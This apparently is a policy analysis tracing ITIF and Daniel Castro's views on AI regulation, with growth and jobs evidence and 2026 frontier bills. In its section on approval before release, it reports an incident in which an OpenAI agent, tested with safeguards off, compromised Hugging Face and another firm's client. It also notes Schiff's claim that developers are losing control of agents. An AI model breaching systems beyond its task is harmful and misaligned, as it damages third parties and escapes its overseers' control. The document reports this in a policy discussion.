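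The question changed again after Trump ordered the government in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). Since 19 October the survey has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The note should prevent most misunderstandings, but two changes of wording in a year make trends harder to follow.

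Other measures give much higher figures. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, but its data come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers aren't a random sample of American firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of the firms in their survey used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Castro wanted to know how far companies had automated their processes, which a yes-or-no question about the last two weeks can't show.

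### Government as a user, and the FUTURE of AI Act

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington asked which government uses of AI deserved attention. Castro replied that agencies weren't measuring what they were already doing. He said a team manager who wanted even automated calendaring had no good place to find approved products or learn about other agencies' experience. He advised the committee to call in agencies' chief information officers and press each agency to pick its top three opportunities for AI and pursue them over the next 12 months.

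A December 2020 executive order required agencies to list their uses of AI, and the 2024 lists contained more than 1,700 entries. The lists address Castro's complaint about measurement, but they don't show whether the tools work. In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda to speed up the use and purchase of AI. These required large agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers, but didn't include the top-three exercise Castro proposed.

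The same memoranda are more cautious than Castro's advice for the private sector. Before an agency uses AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and assess its impact, unless it obtains a waiver. Where appropriate, the agency must also let people have a human review decisions against them. Castro had criticised Europe for requiring companies to offer such reviews.

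On the day of the hearing, Cantwell introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, a bill she had developed with Senator Todd Young of Indiana. It would have created a federal committee to advise on AI's effects on the economy and society. Within hours, Castro welcomed the bill in an ITIF statement, saying it would put the country "on the right track" to a strategy. Congress never passed it, but the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a similar advisory committee.

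### The growth forecasts

Castro's economic case relied on forecasts by consulting firms. McKinsey had estimated that automating knowledge work with AI would generate $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion of value worldwide by 2025. Accenture expected AI to add 2 percentage points to annual American growth by 2035. Young gave what appears to be the same forecast, a rise in annual growth from 2.6 to 4.6 percent. Over ten years, an economy would grow by 29 percent at the lower rate and 57 percent at the higher one.

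The target date for McKinsey's forecast has passed. Nobody can check the figure exactly because it included consumer benefits that GDP doesn't count. But a gain worth around 5 percent of world output should have been easy to notice, and economists are still looking for much smaller effects.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how data centre construction has affected the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. The construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed less to growth once they subtracted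 imports.

Furman's estimate measures the effect of building and equipping data centres, and of the wealth that investors gained. It would be the same if AI had made no worker more productive, so it does not directly test the forecasts Castro cited. Accenture's forecast was about the effects of businesses using AI. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

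Federal Reserve economists also found that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far, and they think the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that output per hour grew about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026. A broader measure, which adjusts for investment and for how intensively firms use their existing staff and machines, grew only 0.07 percent. One year of data on that measure is noisy, but it shows no sign of a boom.

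Accenture's forecast period has nine years left. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent in total over the next three years, or less than 0.3 percent a year. Executives may be underestimating a technology that is improving quickly, and Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, partly because AI is already speeding up research. But growth would have to speed up a great deal to reach the number Castro gave the Senate.

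### The Oxford estimate and the evidence on jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With other researchers, they judged whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgments to rate 702 occupations.

Castro objected that the threatened occupations included fashion models and barbers. His objection was fair because the forecasting model gave barbers an 80 percent chance of automation and hairdressers 11 percent, a difference that is hard to explain.

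He also argued that the implied rise in productivity was only slightly faster than in the mid-1990s, when jobs were plentiful. That is roughly right if he meant the boom later in that decade. If 53 workers could do the work of 100 after 20 years, output per worker would have grown by about 3.2 percent a year, compared with a little under 3 percent in the late 1990s.

Castro's third objection was that the estimate rested on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work and that a lost job is never replaced. When AI makes a company more productive, the company can raise wages or cut prices. People then spend the extra money elsewhere, which creates other jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many people would end up without work, so this is a good reply only to someone who reads 47 percent as a forecast of unemployment.

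Castro overstated his case when he told Young that the study was "not peer reviewed", since an academic journal had published it in January 2017. He also missed a better objection, which is that most jobs combine tasks machines can do with tasks they can't. A 2016 paper for the OECD that took this into account estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

So far, the evidence on total employment supports Castro. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their headcount over the previous six months. In the second round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change, according to Tabarrok. These are shares of businesses, so a large employer that cuts thousands of jobs counts the same as a small shop that cuts one. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects overall,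 but some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They think most of the transition is still to come.

### Concentration, wages and retraining

Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, less worried about the number of jobs than about who would gain from AI, asked whether it would concentrate business in the few companies that could afford it. Castro pointed to Amazon, which he said was "using AI more than anyone" and growing faster than anyone. He added that the mix of occupations was changing more slowly than at any time in 165 years, so fears of disruption were exaggerated.

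Peters challenged both points. He replied that Amazon's growth might be great for Amazon but not for the family shop that has to close. He added that many economists saw a less dynamic economy as a cause of inequality. Wages had stagnated even as productivity rose, so higher productivity alone would not necessarily help ordinary workers.

Peters thought a family shop could never have an AI system like Amazon's. Small firms can now rent powerful AI by the month. In the Census figures that Willison charted to early October 2026, 23.3 percent of businesses with one to four employees used AI, compared with 40.7 percent of those with at least 250. Peters's broader worry has held up better, since Furman found that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

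In a written answer to Peters, Castro argued that automation could still help low-paid workers. Official projections showed the most job growth in restaurants and bars, where pay is low, and he thought higher productivity in such jobs would raise wages. Peters had questioned this link between productivity and wages, and Castro offered no evidence that it had grown stronger.

Castro accepted that some workers would lose their jobs, and he wanted the government to provide strong safety nets, better unemployment insurance and retraining. His reasons were partly political, because people who get no help are more likely to resist automation. American companies were also spending less on training than 15 years earlier, so he proposed a tax credit for employers that train their workers. The 2025 Action Plan made a smaller proposal, asking the Treasury to clarify when employers can pay for AI training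 without the worker owing tax on it.

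## How ITIF carried the position forward, 2018 to 2026

Castro, who had joined ITIF in 2007, stayed there after the hearing. In September 2025 ITIF (2025) announced that he would be its next president, and he succeeded the founder, Robert Atkinson, on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026). From 2017 to 2026 he hardly changed his objection to making developers prove that AI is safe before they release it, but ITIF changed its position on state law and on duties for the companies that build the most powerful models.

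### Accountability instead of transparency

At the hearing, Castro wanted regulators to look at outcomes more than algorithms, but he said little about how they should treat a company whose algorithm causes harm. In May 2018 he and Joshua New, a colleague at the Center for Data Innovation, proposed an answer in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*. They put responsibility on the operator, whoever deploys the algorithm. The operator should have controls to verify that the algorithm works as intended and to find and correct harmful results. As Castro (2023) explained to senators, a regulator would ask whether the operator was negligent or malicious and whether it took reasonable steps against foreseeable risks. Careless operators would face heavier penalties than those acting in good faith.

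Suppose two banks use the same lending tool, and it refuses too many applicants from one ethnic group. The first bank checks its results every month, notices the problem and fixes it. The second never checks, and a journalist exposes the problem two years later. Under New and Castro's approach, the second bank pays a much larger penalty. This improves on the 2017 testimony because it gives companies a reason to look for harm that might otherwise stay hidden, although the incentive is weak for a bank that expects nobody to find out.

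### A wider definition of precaution

Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote ITIF's February 2019 report on the precautionary principle. They mainly argued that rules based on exaggerated fears would slow the development and adoption of AI, and so reduce economic growth, competitiveness and social progress. They listed eleven such policies in three groups: bans on particular uses, requirements for government approval, and strict rules that operators must meet before using AI.

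Only the requirement for approval clearly matches Castro's 2017 definition, which was about proving safety before use. By adding "unnecessary and costly hoops", ITIF stretched the term to cover a lot of ordinary regulation. Europe's rules on automated decisions, which didn't fit the 2017 definition, could now count as precautionary. But the wider definition made the argument more circular, because the two sides usually disagree about whether a rule is unnecessary.

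Several of the report's examples had little to do with safety. Chicago lawmakers proposed in 2016 to ban autonomous vehicles because they would destroy jobs, and a taxi industry group urged New York to ban them for 50 years. San Francisco temporarily kept delivery robots off most sidewalks, then introduced 180-day permits that cost more than $1,400 per robot. Castro and McLaughlin accepted that governments should regulate autonomous vehicles for safety, but not to protect jobs. That distinction is sensible and counts against these policies, but not against a Minnesota bill, also on their list, that would have banned the vehicles until someone proved them safe.

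Castro and McLaughlin also compared AI with genetically modified crops, which some countries banned despite near-unanimous scientific agreement that they are safe. They cited research suggesting that delays in Africa had caused thousands of deaths. The example shows that precaution can kill people, but it is persuasive because scientists had already studied the crops. Their example of radio chips in passports, which privacy advocates once feared, is similarly persuasive in hindsight. Including asbestos would give a different impression, and in 2019 nobody knew whether AI would turn out to be more like asbestos or more like the crops and chips.

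Their reply to Musk was blunter than anything in the testimony. They called his warnings "nonsense" and quoted two experts. Max Versace, who ran the robotics company Neurala, compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, to that of someone accidentally making the space station out of Lego. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington said the *Terminator* scenario had "no chance" of happening. Both were giving opinions about a film plot, but Musk had also argued that governments would react too late, which could be true of a much less dramatic danger.

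### Panic, privacy and liability in 2023

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Castro thought the public mood had become a panic. That November he gave a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of briefings for senators. He drew on a paper about "tech panics" that he and Patrick Grady had published in May.

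Castro argued that critics first exaggerate the risks of a new technology, and that concern then fades as most of the predicted harms fail to appear. He wrote that fears about AI were "quickly reaching the height of hysteria". The pattern he described is a fair reason not to legislate in a hurry, but lawmakers can't use it to tell in advance which fears will prove justified. Castro also said that concern fades partly because courts clarify the law and businesses respond to the public. In those cases, the people who worried may have helped prevent the harm.

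Castro had argued in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* earlier in 2023 that few people proposing "responsible AI" had considered what responsible regulation would involve. Two of his principles, regulating performance instead of process and sectors instead of technologies, came almost directly from the 2017 testimony.

On privacy, he told the forum that AI made some old problems worse but created no fundamentally new ones, since companies were already leaking personal data, watching their employees and inferring things about their customers without it. He therefore opposed a privacy law specifically for AI and wanted Congress to pass a general one that would override state privacy laws and include basic rights, such as opting out of data collection. In 2017 he had credited America's simpler data rules with helping its internet companies. By 2023 California and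 other states had written their own privacy laws, so going without a federal law no longer meant having very little privacy law.

In 2023 Castro also called for performance standards, including error rates by age, race and gender, for any facial recognition system bought with federal money. ITIF's 2019 report had opposed banning government use of the technology. The 2023 proposal is a reasonable middle course. It is closer to precaution than Castro's general position is, because a vendor would have to meet the standard before the government bought its product.

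His proposal on liability matters more for later debates about frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. Castro wanted the law to hold operators responsible rather than the developers of the underlying model. He argued that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but a company that builds a medical service on it should know the medical risks.

Making the operator liable makes sense for a medical service. It works badly when a criminal uses a model to break into computers, because the criminal is then the operator and is unlikely to care about negligence law. The developer may be the only responsible party that could have prevented the attack. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models, placing responsibility almost exactly where Castro had advised Congress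 not to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### From reviewing barriers to overriding the states

In 2017 Castro asked federal and state regulators to look for rules that stood in the way of AI, and he left it to the states to fix their own. His 2023 statement already went further on privacy and data breaches. He wanted a single national standard for notifying people of breaches to replace 50 state laws.

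By November 2025, Castro was applying the same approach to AI itself. His *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) answered 15 common questions about preemption and argued that a general-purpose technology shouldn't have "50 different state rulebooks". The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that spring in a large spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) calls the removal a mistake. In it, Ash Johnson, a senior policy manager, urged Congress to override state AI laws in a separate bill, not in exchange for the child safety and deepfake bills that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House.

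ITIF moved from asking regulators to review barriers to asking Congress to override state law. The reason was practical, since states had passed few AI laws in 2017 but many by 2025.

The case for a single rulebook is strongest for small companies. If it costs $20,000 to comply with each state's law (an invented figure), a start-up selling in all 50 states could pay $1 million, which a company the size of Google would barely notice. A single rulebook saves less if states copy each other's laws, or if a company can comply with the strictest law and sell in every state.

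Preemption also conflicts with Castro's view that specialist regulators should make rules for their own industries. Many of those regulators work for the states, which supervise insurance and license doctors. A broad moratorium could stop a state insurance commissioner from writing rules on how insurers use AI, which is the kind of sector-specific regulation Castro recommended to the Senate.

What replaces the state laws matters too. Johnson thought existing laws were flexible enough to govern AI, but by then the federal government had stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, leaving private lawsuits to enforce that part of the law.

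### Duties for frontier developers

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act that combined preemption of state laws with new federal duties. The largest frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. It would also protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

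ITIF's Center for Data Innovation welcomed the Great American AI Act. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) called its transparency requirements for the most powerful systems, its audits by licensed verifiers and its single federal standard "the right building blocks". She asked for more in places, including stronger independent reviews and a coverage threshold that would keep up with the computing power used in frontier models.

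ITIF therefore now accepts at least two duties specific to frontier developers, transparency and independent audits. Its position on incident reporting is less clear, because the draft required it and Maldonado approved of the draft's "core architecture" without mentioning incident reports. ITIF also supports government testing of frontier models, although Castro wants it to be voluntary. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he asked Congress to increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers.

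These duties differ considerably from what Castro wanted in 2017, which was for regulators to act against companies that had caused tangible harm. The 2026 draft would require developers to disclose information and submit to audits whether or not their models had hurt anyone. This is consistent with ITIF's 2019 test for when to regulate only if ITIF accepts that existing law isn't enough for frontier models. Johnson's statement about existing laws, issued the same month, suggests that it hadn't fully accepted this.

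Maldonado's position is also somewhat at odds with Castro's. A month earlier, Castro had contrasted CAISI, which collaborates with companies, with the EU, which he said relies on "compliance obligations and penalties", and called the EU an adversary. A law with fines of $1 million a day is fairly close to the European model. ITIF had wanted state laws overridden for some time and may have accepted the duties in exchange, though Maldonado didn't present them as a concession.

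Later bills will make this easier to judge. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which based developers' duties on how much they spend on AI research. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, that the bill would replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform standards. ITIF does not appear to have issued a statement on it. Trahan has since revised the bill again, without Obernolte as a sponsor, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in force. Supporting audits under those terms would show that ITIF values them for their own sake.

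### Two coalitions

On 16 November 2026, Castro described Congress's choice between two alliances in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*. He put progressive Democrats and populist Republicans in the first, citing the cooperation between Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. He expected this alliance to support pauses in AI development, moratoriums on data centres, heavy taxes on AI companies and broad regulation of model safety. He put "pragmatic" members of both parties who want American leadership in AI and faster adoption in the second.

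Castro was partly replying to Third Way, a centrist think tank that had proposed a middle ground between opposing any meaningful oversight and banning or pausing AI. He agreed that safety guardrails and help for workers were important, but complained that Third Way had left out what the government should do to spread the technology, which had also been his main subject in 2017.

Much of his agenda was familiar, including more public research, fewer barriers to experimentation and help for workers moving into better jobs. He added a national robotics strategy and more federal money for AI safety research. He also wanted data centre operators to pay their fair share of electricity costs and meet environmental standards. His priorities had changed since 2017, when he wanted to start with industries that face foreign competition. In 2026 he named health care, education and transport, where he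 thought AI could improve services and cut costs. Most hospitals and schools have no foreign rivals, so the argument for the newer list depends less on competing with other countries and more on benefits that voters would notice.

Not everyone fits into one of the two coalitions. A person can want hospitals to adopt AI quickly and also want the government to check the few models that might help someone attack a power grid. The Trump administration doesn't fit into one either, since it has promoted AI adoption while considering the strictest of the rules Castro opposes.

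### Approval before release

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. Castro had used almost the same words in 2017 to define the precautionary principle, though nobody at the hearing had proposed such a rule for AI in general. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon softened Hassett's message, saying the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

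The idea survived in another form. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 to put approval into law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would create a full licensing regime for advanced models and in effect formalise what the administration already does. Like the two other proposals the paper compares it with, it would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and would not override stronger state laws.

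| Proposal | Who would test models | Government's power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Could block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Would have to approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

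Schiff (2026) had given his reasons for wanting a law in September. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* said that developers were already losing control of AI agents and that the technology was advancing much faster than people had expected. Schiff argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He particularly liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, and he wanted legislation because voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them. These are good reasons for oversight, but they don't show that the government should have to approve each release.

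A better argument for approval is that some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. Castro's 2017 argument that programmers can quickly fix faulty code fails in that case, and also when someone uses a model to do serious damage in the first week after its release.

Castro had argued against approval in May, seven months before Schiff's bill. He accepted that concerns about AI and cybersecurity were "legitimate", which was very different from ITIF's reply to Musk, but he gave several reasons why approval was the wrong response.

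He rejected the comparison with medicines because AI models are information products, closer to software or speech, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it. That reasoning fits a model that only writes text much better than it fits an agent, which can act in ways a book can't. In July 2026 OpenAI accepted responsibility for a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during an evaluation, and that its agent also compromised a client of another firm. Because the incident happened during testing, a rule that applied only at release might not have prevented it. The SAFE AI Act would cover this kind of case better, because the government would test models before companies used them internally.

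Castro also warned that reviews would cause delays. Companies develop new models in months, and he noted that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. If a company finished a model every four months, it would have 15 newer ones by the time a five-year review of the first ended. A six-week review would delay each model by six weeks. His objection is decisive against an aircraft-style process but much weaker against a short one, so its strength depends largely on whether Congress sets a deadline and gives the regulator enough staff to meet it.

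Castro's hardest warning to answer is that an administration that can hold up a company's products can punish it for unrelated disagreements. He pointed to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. But an unpublished framework also allows this kind of punishment. Castro himself recognised the danger of informal pressure, writing that the government might impose conditions through its contracts with AI companies. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could leave officials with less discretion than they have now. Castro would prefer that officials had no power to hold up products, but by December they already had it.

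Finally, Castro argued that approval would burden American companies while other countries kept releasing models that anyone could download. This limits what an American law can achieve, but if foreign models are some months behind, delaying the release of the most dangerous capabilities still gives defenders those months to repair their software. He wanted a major effort to improve cybersecurity, which would need time.

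The MONITOR Act is much narrower than the rule Castro described in 2017. It covers advanced models, so a bank's lending tool would not need a licence just because it uses AI. The Act is closer to the exception that ITIF's 2019 report made for nuclear power. Castro's May article explains why AI models are unlike medicines but doesn't discuss whether the most powerful ones are like nuclear power.
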